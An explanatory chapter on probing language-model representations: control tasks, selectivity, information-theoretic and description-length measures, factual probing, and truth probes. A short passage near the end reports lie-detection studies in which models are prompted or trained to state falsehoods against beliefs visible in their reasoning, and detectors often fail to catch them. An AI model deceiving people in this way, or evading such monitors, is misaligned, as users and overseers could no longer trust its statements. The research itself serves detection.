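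## Whether the result belongs to the representation or to the classifier

Li and Kim's grammaticality probe was only the difference between two averages, so it had little room to learn the task by itself. Most probes have much more. Suppose a large probe receives an arbitrary code number for each word instead of a representation. From a treebank it can still learn that number 4,017, which stands for "cabinet", is a noun. Because most words have one usual part of speech, it will label about nine words in ten correctly, even though the code numbers contain no information about grammar. If the same probe gets 97% right using a language model's vectors, that score alone doesn't show how much the vectors contributed and how much the probe learned from the treebank.

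Hewitt and Liang (2019) argue in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a flexible enough probe with enough labelled data can learn any task from a representation that preserves its input.

### Probing an untrained network

One control is the random-model baseline, which repeats the analysis on a network whose weights are still random. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, used one when comparing several ways of training an LSTM, including translation and next-word prediction. For the baseline, they randomly initialized all the weights of an LSTM, including the word embeddings, and did not train them.

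Their probe was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that passes the representation through at least one hidden layer before choosing a label. Unlike a linear probe, an MLP can respond to combinations of coordinates. The probe had to predict 45 parts of speech and 1,327 supertags, which describe how a word combines with its neighbours. For instance, the supertag of a transitive verb shows that it takes an object on its right and a subject on its left. The table gives accuracies in percent for the first layer above the embeddings. "Lookup" gives every word its most frequent label in the probe's training data. The trained network is a bidirectional language model trained on 63 million sentences.

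| Task | Method | All probe data | 10% of it | 1% of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Lookup | 89.9 | 88.6 | 81.8 |
| Part of speech | Probe on untrained LSTM | 93.7 | 90.5 | 74.5 |
| Part of speech | Probe on language model | 96.7 | 96.0 | 94.8 |
| Supertag | Lookup | 71.6 | 68.3 | 62.3 |
| Supertag | Probe on untrained LSTM | 85.4 | 77.0 | 60.9 |
| Supertag | Probe on language model | 93.0 | 90.1 | 83.9 |

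When the classifier is trained on all the data, the untrained network scores within three points of the trained one on parts of speech. The trained network's 96.7% alone would therefore overstate what the language model learned, since random weights achieve much of the same result. With 1% of the data, about 400 sentences, the gap grows to 20 points and the untrained network does worse than lookup.

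An untrained LSTM still mixes each word with its neighbours in an arbitrary but fixed way, so "dogs" gets one vector after "the" and another after "sailor". Zhang and Bowman suspected that this helps a probe with plenty of training data, because the probe can memorize which mixtures go with which labels. To test this, they trained classifiers to identify a neighbouring word from a representation, choosing from about 1,000 words. The classifiers did better with untrained LSTMs than with any trained one. The trained networks had therefore kept less of the information a probe could use to memorize labels, but they still did better on grammar, which is good evidence that they had learned something about it.

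The untrained baseline also affects claims about layers. Parts of speech were easier to predict from the first layer than from the second in most of the trained networks, but the same was true of the untrained ones. Zhang and Bowman concluded that the pattern may come from the LSTM's design rather than from training. Profiles of accuracy by layer, like those in the debate over BERT's pipeline, therefore need to be compared with profiles from an untrained model.

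### Control tasks

A random-model baseline keeps the task and changes the representation. Hewitt and Liang did the opposite. They kept the representation and replaced the task with one that has the same inputs and possible outputs but no linguistic content. In their control task for part of speech, every word type (a distinct word, however often it occurs) gets a random label, which it keeps in every sentence. They drew the labels in proportion to the frequencies of the real ones, so that common tags stayed common. A vocabulary of six words might come out like this:

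| Word type | Real part of speech | Control label |
|---|---|---|
| the | determiner | noun |
| sailor | noun | verb |
| dogs | noun or verb, depending on the sentence | determiner |
| hatch | noun | noun |
| he | pronoun | noun |
| chases | verb | pronoun |

The correct answer for "The sailor dogs the hatch" is now "noun, verb, determiner, noun, noun", and for "He chases the dogs" it is "noun, pronoun, noun, determiner". "Dogs" has the same control label in both, although its part of speech changes. The labels follow no rule, so the fact that "sailor" and "hatch" are both nouns doesn't help predict them. The probe has to recognize each word and memorize its label, and it can only guess on words missing from its training data.

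Dependency edges need a different control task, because the correct output is the position of a word's head and sentences vary in length. The task randomly assigns each word type one of three heads: the word itself, the first word of the sentence or the last word. Suppose "sailor" is assigned the last word and "hatch" the first. In "The sailor dogs the hatch", the control answer for "sailor" is "hatch", whereas its real head is "dogs", and the control answer for "hatch" is the opening "The". The score excludes "dogs" because it is the root of the real tree.

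Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the linguistic task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A probe has high selectivity when it does well on the real labels and much worse on random ones. In Starace and colleagues' RoBERTa experiment, for example, the probe scored 95.6% on parts of speech and 63% on random labels, a selectivity of about 33 points.

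### Which probes are selective

Hewitt and Liang applied several probes to the first layer of ELMo above its word embeddings. For dependency edges, the counterpart of a linear probe is a bilinear one, which scores a pair of words by multiplying their two vectors through a learned matrix. These are the results without any restriction on the probes, in percent:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control | Selectivity | Dependency edges | Control | Selectivity |
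|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear / bilinear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

(The paper's running text gives the bilinear probe a selectivity of 16.7, but its table lists that value under a later experiment with dropout.)

Adding one hidden layer to the probe raises part-of-speech accuracy by a tenth of a point and accuracy on random labels by more than 21 points. The MLP's 97.3% is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2%. Choosing a probe for dependency edges is harder, because the MLPs are better at the linguistic task by three to five points, so some information about trees may be present in a form that a bilinear probe can't reach. But the MLPs learn the arbitrary attachment rules about as well as the grammar,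 and one of them learns the arbitrary rules slightly better. Hewitt and Liang prefer to think of probes as craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as on their materials, rather than as thermometers, the comparison Alain and Bengio had made.

Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the usual way to regularize probes, but it did little to make MLPs more selective. With a dropout rate of 0.4, the selectivity of the one-layer MLP on parts of speech fell from 4.5 to 4.1. Dropout did help the bilinear probe, raising its selectivity from 6.6 to 16.7. Stopping the training early made almost no difference on parts of speech, though it improved the MLPs for dependency edges. These methods are meant to help a model do well on new data, which is probably why they are weak here. A memorized control label is still correct when the same word appears in the test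 sentences, so a probe that memorizes these labels can still do well on new data.

Shrinking the hidden layer worked much better. With 10 units instead of 1,000, the one-layer MLP still got 97.2% of parts of speech right, but its control accuracy fell to 80.6%, for a selectivity of 16.6. If the representation already groups nouns with nouns, ten units are enough to preserve that grouping, but they limit how well the probe can memorize thousands of arbitrary assignments. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also worked at the right strength, especially for dependency edges, where it raised the one-layer MLP's selectivity from −0.7 to 6.2. Cutting the training data helped with parts of speech but reduced accuracy on the real task too much for dependency edges. None of these methods worked over a broad range of settings, so researchers have to search for settings that make an MLP selective,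 while linear probes were fairly selective from the start.

The two kinds of probe also made different mistakes. The MLP was better at telling adjectives from nouns before another noun, as in "rental equipment". But it often labelled "Systems" in the company name "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, while the treebank labels it as singular. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the MLP detected separate signs that the word was plural and that it was part of a name, then combined them itself. If so, the error comes from the probe, though it could easily be mistaken for a flaw in ELMo's representations.

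### Why ELMo's layers change places

Earlier studies had found that parts of speech are slightly easier to predict from ELMo's first contextual layer than from its second. Selectivity reverses the order. The table gives Hewitt and Liang's results for linear and bilinear probes, with a random-model baseline that keeps ELMo's trained word embeddings and puts an untrained LSTM on top. (Their figures for the bilinear probe on the first layer differ slightly from those of the previous experiment.)

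| Representation | Part of speech | Selectivity | Dependency edges | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM on ELMo's embeddings | 96.3 | 20.6 | 79.9 | −4.3 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 89.7 | 6.7 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 84.5 | 6.2 |

From the first layer to the second, accuracy on parts of speech drops by 0.6 points, while accuracy on the control task drops by 6 points, from 71.2% to 65.2%, probably because a word's identity is easier to recover near the embeddings. A probe can guess the part of speech from a word's identity, so on the second layer it must rely more on whatever else the vector encodes. The second layer and the untrained LSTM have almost equal accuracies, but their selectivities are more than ten points apart, so the similar accuracy doesn't show that the second layer has learned nothing about parts of speech. For dependency edges, the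 second layer's advantage in selectivity is much less clear. The bilinear probe is slightly more selective on the first layer, and the one-layer MLP on the second.

This comparison depends on the fact that control accuracy changes with the representation, which is awkward, because Hewitt and Liang also say that only the probe can learn a control task. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, made the difficulty explicit. They wanted to do without a separate classifier. They gave GPT-2, a left-to-right model, a sentence followed by the word in question, and trained a prefix, a series of 200 artificial vectors placed before the text, until the model's next-token prediction was the right label. The model itself stayed frozen. They compared this with ordinary probes, on the trained GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights:

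| Method | Trained GPT-2: part of speech | Control | Random GPT-2: part of speech | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |
| MLP | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Trained prefix | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |

The two controls give conflicting results for the prefix. It is the best of these tools when judged by the random model, where it learns almost nothing on its own, given that always guessing the most common tag would give 12.6% accuracy. But it is the worst when judged by selectivity on the trained model, with 19.8 points against the linear probe's 40.8. If control accuracy measured only the probe's capacity to memorize, it should have stayed about the same on the random GPT-2. Instead it fell for every method, from 74.5% to 7.7% for the prefix. Li and colleagues conclude that control accuracy also depends on the representation.

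A control task has random labels, but the probe still has to identify the word it is looking at, and some representations make that easier than others. Selectivity is therefore safest for comparing different probes on the same representation. Across layers or models, higher selectivity can mean that the representation encodes grammar better or just that word identity is harder to recover from it. Random-model baselines have a different weakness, since their level varies so much with the set-up. An MLP got 93.7% of parts of speech right from Zhang and Bowman's random LSTM and 47.9% from the random GPT-2 used here, after a single pass through the training data.

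### The information-theoretic objection

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected to the question itself. Hewitt and Liang had asked whether a representation encodes linguistic structure or the probe has just learned the task, and Pimentel and colleagues call this a "false dichotomy". If probing is supposed to measure how much information the representation $R$ contains about the label $T$, they argue, then the quantity to estimate is the mutual information

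$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R),$$

where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label in bits and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the representation. Nobody can compute $H(T \mid R)$ directly, but a probe $q$ gives an upper bound, because its cross-entropy (its average penalty for putting too little probability on the right label) is

$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T \mid R) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q).$$

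The last term measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones and is never negative. A better probe makes it smaller and so gives a better estimate. On this view, one should always use the most accurate probe available, and weakening it to increase selectivity makes the estimate worse.

The argument then becomes an objection to probing as a whole. The model computes $R$ from the sentence $S$, so $I(T;R) \le I(T;S)$ by the data-processing inequality, which Alain and Bengio had already applied to image classifiers. Pimentel and colleagues add the reverse inequality. Vectors of real numbers have so many possible values that two different words in context will practically never get the same one. In principle, then, one can recover the sentence from the vectors, so $I(T;R) \ge I(T;S)$. The two quantities must be equal, so even without an experiment, one knows that BERT's representations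 contain exactly as much information about syntax as the plain text does. A perfect probe would measure how predictable the labels are from English sentences, and its result would not depend on BERT.

They also object to the control task. Its ideal solution is a lookup table that returns the label each word had in training and the most common label for new words, so maximizing selectivity means choosing a probe that is bad at memorizing. But speakers also have to memorize, for example when they learn words. They point out that the MLP was the more accurate probe overall despite its mistake with "Systems", and they see the mistake as a reason to use an even better probe.

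Pimentel and colleagues instead propose a control function, which replaces each contextual vector with one that depends only on the word type, such as a static fastText embedding. Comparing how much uncertainty about the label remains with each vector shows how much the context adds. They tried this with multilingual BERT in eleven languages. English part-of-speech labels have an entropy of 3.61 bits, of which 0.39 remain with fastText and 0.23 with BERT, a gain of 0.16 bits or 4.4% of the total. BERT improved on fastText in only five of the languages for parts of speech and in all eleven for dependency labels, where the largest gain was 12%, in English. They conclude that part-of-speech labelling is not a very informative probing task, because most words aren't ambiguous enough.

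That conclusion is convincing for parts of speech, though the percentages make BERT look weaker than it is. For English dependency labels, fastText leaves 1.00 bit of uncertainty and BERT leaves 0.45, so BERT removes more than half of the uncertainty that remains when only the word is known.

In Turkish, BERT appears to contain 0.13 bits less information about parts of speech than fastText. In theory this is impossible, because a word can be recovered from its BERT vector, and the word determines its fastText vector. The estimate is off because the probe learns from a finite treebank. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) gives a condition for a reliable estimate, which is that the probe must fit both tasks about equally well so that the two KL terms cancel. The Turkish probe evidently did not meet this condition.

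So even the best of 50 trained probes for each estimate couldn't extract all the information that must be there in principle. The main reply to the objection is the same point Alain and Bengio made about images, that layers differ in how easy the information is to extract. Ease matters because the model's own later layers are also limited in what they can extract. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and end by recommending that the field study ease of extraction, which, as far as they knew, nobody had properly defined.

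### Usable information

One definition of usable information considers only a limited set of probes, $\mathcal{V}$, such as all linear ones. Let $H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R)$ be the lowest cross-entropy that any of these probes can reach when predicting $T$ from $R$. The usable information in $R$ about $T$, written $I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T)$, is how much lower this is than the lowest cross-entropy they can reach without $R$. The data-processing inequality does not apply to usable information, so a layer can add usable information about syntax, just as turning Alain and Bengio's hexadecimal dump back into a photograph would add usable information about the lion.

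*Conditional probing* (2021) uses this to correct a common way of comparing a representation with a baseline $B$, for instance a model's static word embeddings. Usually researchers train one probe on $R$ and another on $B$ and subtract the scores. With cross-entropy as the score, this estimates

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R) = I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T) - I_{\mathcal{V}}(B \to T).$$

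Conditional probing gives the baseline to both probes. The first sees $B$ and a row of zeros where the representation would be, and the second sees $B$ and $R$ together:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid B, R) = I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T \mid B).$$

Suppose that word embeddings ($B$) leave 0.40 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech, an upper layer ($R$) leaves 0.38, and the two together leave 0.20. Simple subtraction gives the layer's contribution as 0.02 bits (0.40 − 0.38), while conditional probing gives it as 0.20 (0.40 − 0.20). The layer adds a lot of information from the context but makes word identity harder to use, and in the subtraction this loss nearly cancels the gain. With unlimited probes, the two methods would give the same answer because everything in $B$ could be recovered from $R$.

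This deals with the problem of ELMo's second layer more directly than selectivity does. Access to word identity no longer counts for or against a layer, because both probes have it. But the result still depends on the researcher's choice of $\mathcal{V}$.

### Counting the bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, let the probe be as flexible as it likes but charge it for what it has to learn. Imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the representations $x_1, \dots, x_n$ of $n$ words. Only the sender has the labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$, each of which is one of $K$ classes, and wants to transmit them in as few bits as possible. If both already had the same trained probe $p$, a label with probability $p(y_i \mid x_i)$ would cost $-\log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i)$ bits. Probability ½ costs one bit, and a certain label costs nothing. The total,

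$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i),$$

is the cross-entropy that one minimizes in training a probe anyway, so good prediction and good compression are the same thing.

The receiver, however, has no trained probe, and transmitting the weights would cost bits too. The online code gets round this. Sender and receiver agree in advance on the probe's design, its training procedure and its random seed. The sender transmits the first $t_1$ labels without any model, at $\log_2 K$ bits each. Both sides now have the same $t_1$ labelled examples, so both can train a probe on them and arrive at identical weights $\theta_1$. The sender uses this probe to encode the labels up to $t_2$, both sides retrain on everything so far, and they go on like this until $t_S = n$. The description length is the sum of all the blocks:

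$$L = t_1 \log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \;\sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}(y_j \mid x_j).$$

Each probe predicts labels it was not trained on. If the representation makes the task easy, a few examples are enough to train the probe, and the labels in later blocks take few bits to encode.

Take 16 words and four classes, so that a label without a model costs 2 bits and the whole set costs 32. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the probe gives the right label the same probability for every word in a block:

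| Words sent | Probe has seen | Real task: probability of right label | Bits | Control task: probability of right label | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | nothing | 0.25 | 4.0 | 0.25 | 4.0 |
| 3–4 | 2 words | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 4.0 |
| 5–8 | 4 words | 0.80 | 1.3 | 0.40 | 5.3 |
| 9–16 | 8 words | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 4.1 |
| Total | | | 7.9 | | 17.4 |

Suppose that a probe trained on all 16 words gives the right label a probability of 0.95 on both tasks. Its accuracy is the same on both, but the control labels took more than twice as many bits to encode. Encoding all 16 labels with that final probe would take 1.2 bits for either task. Voita and Titov treat the remaining bits, 6.7 for the real task and 16.2 for the control, as the length of the probe's own description.

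They tested the method on ELMo with 950,000 training words and 45 parts of speech. The probe was the two-layer MLP that Hewitt and Liang had found very unselective. Code lengths are in kilobits, and encoding the labels without a model would take about 5,100 kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, control | Online code, real | Online code, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
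| First | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On the embeddings, the probe is more accurate on the control task's random labels than on the real ones. The probe can't tell the noun "dogs" from the verb by the embedding alone, but the random labels have no such ambiguity. The random labels still take almost twice as many bits to encode as the real ones. On the first layer they take more than five times as many, although the accuracies differ by less than six percentage points.

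Description length also depended less on arbitrary choices than accuracy did. Voita and Titov tried ten versions of the MLP on the embeddings. Accuracy failed to favour the real task in eight of them, but description length favoured it in all ten. The first layer had higher accuracy than the second with one random seed (97.48% against 97.31%) and lower accuracy with another (97.38% against 97.48%), while the two layers' description lengths were always well apart.

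A second method, the variational code, gave similar numbers. It counts the code length of the weights directly. Training produces a distribution $\beta$ over the weights instead of single values, and the code length of the weights is $\mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\Vert\, \alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is a distribution that sender and receiver agreed on beforehand. Weights that need not be precise add little to the total length, and training removes units whose weights add more to it than they save in encoding the labels. On the first layer, the probe for real parts of speech shrank from 1,000 units in each hidden layer to 55 and 35, and the probe for random labels only to 272 and 260. Hewitt and Liang had needed a manual search to find that a small hidden layer was enough.

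Description length also separates trained networks from untrained ones. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's embeddings and replaced the weights above them with random ones. For parts of speech, probes on the first layer reached 97.8% accuracy with the trained network and 95.7% with the random one, but their online codes were 192 and 294 kilobits. For phrase types, such as noun phrase or verb phrase, random layers hardly improved on the embeddings alone, shortening the code from 1,149 kilobits to 1,081, while the trained first layer shortened it to 570.

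This is consistent with Pimentel and colleagues' argument. The mutual information between labels and representations limits how many bits a code can save on average, and description length shows how hard it is to approach that limit. A trained and a random ELMo may contain the same information, but encoding the same part-of-speech labels takes 50% more bits with the random one.

However, the method doesn't settle which of ELMo's layers is better at parts of speech. The first layer has the shorter code for the real labels, which agrees with accuracy and contradicts selectivity. But if one subtracts the real code length from the control code length, by analogy with selectivity, the difference is larger for the second layer (602 kilobits) than for the first (419). The choice between the measures depends on whether easy access to word identity should count. If the aim is to know how easily a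 later component could get the part of speech, it should count, and the first layer is better.

### Control tasks on newer models

Control tasks have remained the more common check. Barez and colleagues devote a section to them in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, and several recent studies apply them to models and languages that the early work did not cover.

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models, from BERT to the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, in six languages. One probe predicted a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, and another predicted its lexeme, the dictionary word it is a form of ("walk" for "walked"). Inflection was easy to decode at every layer. Linear probes were over 90% accurate in most languages, with selectivity between 40 and 60 points, and were again more selective than MLPs. The lexeme was also easy to decode in early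 layers, often with over 80% accuracy, but selectivity was close to zero at every layer. Li and Subramani infer that the high accuracy mostly reflects surface correlations.

The control task may not be a fair test for lexemes. A word form nearly always belongs to one lexeme, so the real task is close to a lookup table, and a probe that can memorize one table can memorize the other. Only the link between forms such as "walk" and "walked" gives the real task an advantage, so selectivity should be near zero whether or not the model represents lexemes well. For inflection, thousands of words share a few categories, so if the model represents the category, a probe can score much higher on the real task than on the control.

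Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, built a part-of-speech control task for six languages and probed seven multilingual models. Selectivity was positive at every layer in all the languages except Igbo, whose language family is rare in the training data of all seven models. In the other five, it started low, rose through the middle layers and fell slightly at the end. For two other tasks, they used random baselines instead, because a control task assigns a random label to each word type, whereas a news topic belongs to a whole text and the name of a person or place can span several words. In Luganda, some layers of the trained models did worse on news topics than an untrained LSTM, which the raw accuracies would not have shown.

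Such checks are not yet routine. In *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025) probed versions of Llama for aspects of word meaning, and added control tasks with random labels because a reviewer asked for them. They also sensibly ran the models on the probed words in isolation, which shows directly whether the surrounding sentence contributes anything.

*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) tracks selectivity over a model's training, and its results show how selectivity depends on the control task. Control scores hardly changed during training, so for many properties the selectivity curve was just the ordinary probe score shifted down. For properties of word sequences, it was shifted up because the control scores being subtracted were negative. These probes were scored by $R^2$, the share of variation that the probe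 explains, which is negative when the probe does worse than always predicting the average. The control probe's $R^2$ was negative because none of the test sequences had appeared in its training data, so memorization could not help it.

Selectivity for dependency length and for a word's depth in the tree was negative at every point in training. Both properties depend more on the sentence than on the word, so memorizing a random value for each word is easier for a probe than predicting the true one. But selectivity rose steadily during training, which suggests that the models learned something about both properties despite the negative values.

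## Probing for facts

A probe for parts of speech can learn a rule, such as a direction that separates nouns from other words, and apply it to words that weren't in its training data. Facts about particular people and things mostly don't follow such rules. Knowing that Dante was born in Florence doesn't help predict where John Donne was born. A probe trained on Donne's birthplace can memorize it, so researchers test probes on facts that weren't used in training. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, showed that this separation isn't enough to ensure that a right answer about someone new comes from the language model.

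### Filling in the blank

The best-known test of factual knowledge, LAMA ("language model analysis"), involves no training. Petroni and colleagues introduced it in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019). Each fact consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as Dante, place of birth and Florence. A hand-written template for the relation turns the fact into a sentence with a gap, "Dante was born in ___", and the model ranks every word in a fixed vocabulary as a candidate for the gap. The version that most later work uses has up to 1,000 facts for each of 41 relations from Wikidata, a public database. In that version, the model is right if it ranks the correct word first, and every answer is a single token because BERT fills one gap with one token.

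BERT got 31.1% of these facts right. Petroni and colleagues regarded such scores as a lower bound, since a model might fail on one wording and succeed on another. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (2019), Jiang, Xu and colleagues give the example of "Obama is a ___ by profession" and "Obama worked as a ___". They collected alternative wordings by text mining and paraphrasing, and raised the score to 39.6% by combining the answers.

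Shin and colleagues abandoned natural wording in *AutoPrompt* (2020), which puts a few arbitrary tokens between the subject and the gap. The method uses gradients to estimate which replacement for one of these tokens would most raise the probability of the right answers on a set of training facts, makes that replacement, and repeats. The resulting prompt for a person's citizenship contains the words "badminton pieces internationally representing". Zhong and colleagues' OptiPrompt directly optimizes the vectors between the subject and the gap, which need not match any token. Li and colleagues' trained prefix for parts of speech works on the same principle. AutoPrompt reached 42.2% and OptiPrompt 48.6%, both with BERT's weights frozen.

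### Recall or guesswork

BERT may contain fewer than 48.6% of the facts, because the prompts could have learned some answers from patterns in their training data, which had about 1,000 facts per relation. Some answers are very common. For example, 72% of the "continent" examples are about places in Antarctica. Other answers appear in the subject's name, as when the question asks who makes the Chevrolet Impala. Zhong and colleagues trained a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts how often each word in a subject's name occurs with each answer. Without any language model, it got 24.6% of LAMA right, and 62.0% of the questions about manufacturers.

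To see whether prompts exploit such patterns, they optimized prompts for a copy of BERT with random weights. This random-model baseline is especially clear here because an untrained network has no stored facts to retrieve. On a slightly reduced set of facts, OptiPrompt scored 50.8% with the trained BERT and 19.9% with the random one. Nearly all of the random network's correct answers came from prompts that made it give the most common answer.

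AutoPrompt scored 44.6% with the trained network and 0.0% with the random one, but this control can miss what the method does in a trained network, because searching over tokens is harder in a random one. With the trained BERT, AutoPrompt found prompts for six relations that produced the most common answer more than 95% of the time. One of them makes BERT answer "bishop" for every person whose position it has to name. Even choosing among ordinary wordings can have this effect. Adding "a" to the end of "has the position of", as one of Jiang and colleagues' prompts does, raised BERT's share of "bishop" answers from 9.5% to 50.9%, although the true share is 27.3%.

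Zhong and colleagues therefore divided LAMA into "easy" and "hard" facts. A fact is easy if at least one of three models can predict it after training on the other facts: the naive Bayes classifier, a BERT with random word embeddings, or a BERT whose weights are all random. The remaining facts are hard. The table gives accuracies in percent.

| Prompt | 10,546 easy facts | 23,493 hard facts |
|---|---|---|
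| Hand-written | 41.5 | 24.3 |
| Mined and paraphrased | 47.0 | 25.6 |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2 | 26.7 |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6 | 33.0 |

AutoPrompt beats the hand-written prompts by 26.7 points on the easy facts but by only 2.4 on the hard ones, so most of what it seemed to reveal about BERT could have come from the facts used to train the prompts. OptiPrompt's gain of 8.7 points on the hard facts is better evidence that a good prompt can draw out more than a hand-written one. Training a prompt can also make an answer worse. BERT places Snowdon in "Wales" with the hand-written prompt, which is true although the expected answer is a continent, but in "Antarctica" with either AutoPrompt or OptiPrompt.

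The division is only a rough guide. BERT may well have learned some of the easy facts, and a better guesser might get some of the hard ones right. Guessing also raises the score of hand-written prompts, because BERT tends to place people with Italian-sounding names in Rome. On a version of LAMA without such helpful names, that score drops from 31.1% to 21.8%. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) lists further objections, including that models' answers are inconsistent when the question is paraphrased or negated. However, *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) found that models hold more facts than even the best single template reveals. Lucky guesses can therefore inflate a LAMA score while unsuitable wording lowers it, and the two errors don't necessarily cancel out.

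### Maps, dates and truth

One can look for a fact in a model's representations instead of asking the model for it. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark looked for geographical coordinates and dates in the representations of names. Their probe is a linear regression, $\hat{y} = Wh + b$, where $\hat{y}$ is a latitude and longitude or a single date instead of a set of class scores. If the probe works, some directions in the model's activation space correspond to latitude, longitude or time.

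A probe can also guess where a town is from its name, because place names often show which language they come from. If it has learned to put Polish-looking names in Poland, it will be only a few hundred kilometres off, so a small average error doesn't show that the model knows where each town is. A more informative test is whether the probe orders towns within a country correctly, or whether it works in a country missing from its training data.

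Probing for truth is more ambitious, since a probe that could recognize it would apply to facts of every kind. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark collected true and false statements and trained probes on the model's representations to tell them apart. They concluded that sufficiently large models represent the truth of a statement linearly. Their preferred method, mass-mean probing, is based on the difference between two averages, as is Li and Kim's later probe for grammaticality.

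Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained on statements without "not" fail on the negated versions. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) confirms this and shows that the failure depends on the layer. It measures performance by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. From layer 4 on, probes trained on simple statements were nearly perfect on statements of the same kind. But between layers 4 and 10, their AUC on negated statements was close to 0, where guessing would give 0.5, so they almost always scored false statements above true ones.

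A probe that is so consistently wrong must have found something, and it may have detected whether the things in a sentence are associated. Such a probe would call both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" true, because both pair Paris with France, and would call "Paris is not in Japan" false. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe generalized well to negation, which suggests that the model has combined the association with the "not" by then.

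Probes trained on one topic or task often fail on another. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reviews the conflicting results. In one earlier study, probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on others, while training on more than 40 datasets made them much more robust. The paper proposes that models have both general truth directions and directions specific to one domain. If so, a probe trained on a narrow set of statements can easily learn a domain-specific direction that is useless elsewhere.

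Much of the signal may also reflect something other than truth. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it has learned. They found that errors resting on a strong association, such as naming Sydney as the capital of Australia, have representations that largely overlap with those of correct answers, and that standard detection methods fail on them.

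Lie detection is a harder test for truth probes because the model's output no longer matches the truth. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and many of the eight probes they tried failed to flag the falsehoods. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested 31 open-weight models with up to a trillion parameters. When a prompt made the models lie, two kinds of activation probe worked better on more capable models, but both did much worse on 13 models trained to say the opposite of beliefs that Cooney had verified in their written reasoning. He concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

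### Knowing an answer without giving it

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked whether models contain facts that they don't express. Comparing a probe's accuracy with the model's won't settle this, because recognizing that an answer is wrong doesn't require knowing the right one. They therefore define knowledge of a fact by how well one can rank answers to the same question. Let $A$ be the set of correct answers to a question $q$, including different ways of writing them, and $W$ a set of plausible wrong ones. For any method $S$ of scoring answers,

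$$K_q = \frac{1}{|A|\,|W|}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{w \in W} \mathbf{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,w)\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the correct answer has the higher score and 0 otherwise. $K_q$ is the share of pairs in the right order, and knowledge is perfect when it equals 1. If $S$ may use only the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, $K_q$ measures external knowledge. If $S$ may use hidden states, it measures internal knowledge. A model has hidden knowledge when some internal method does clearly better, over a whole set of facts, than every external one.

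The researchers tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, which they chose because the answers are unambiguous and hard to guess. For each question, they took the model's top answer and sampled another 1,000. The correct answer did not come up for 64% of questions, so they added it. A larger model from a different family labeled each answer as correct or incorrect. They checked 1,080 of these labels by hand and estimated that more than 99% were right.

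Two of the three external scores were the probability of generating the answer, with and without an adjustment for length. The third was the probability the model assigned to "correct" when asked whether a proposed answer was correct. The internal score came from a linear probe on the representation of the question and answer together.

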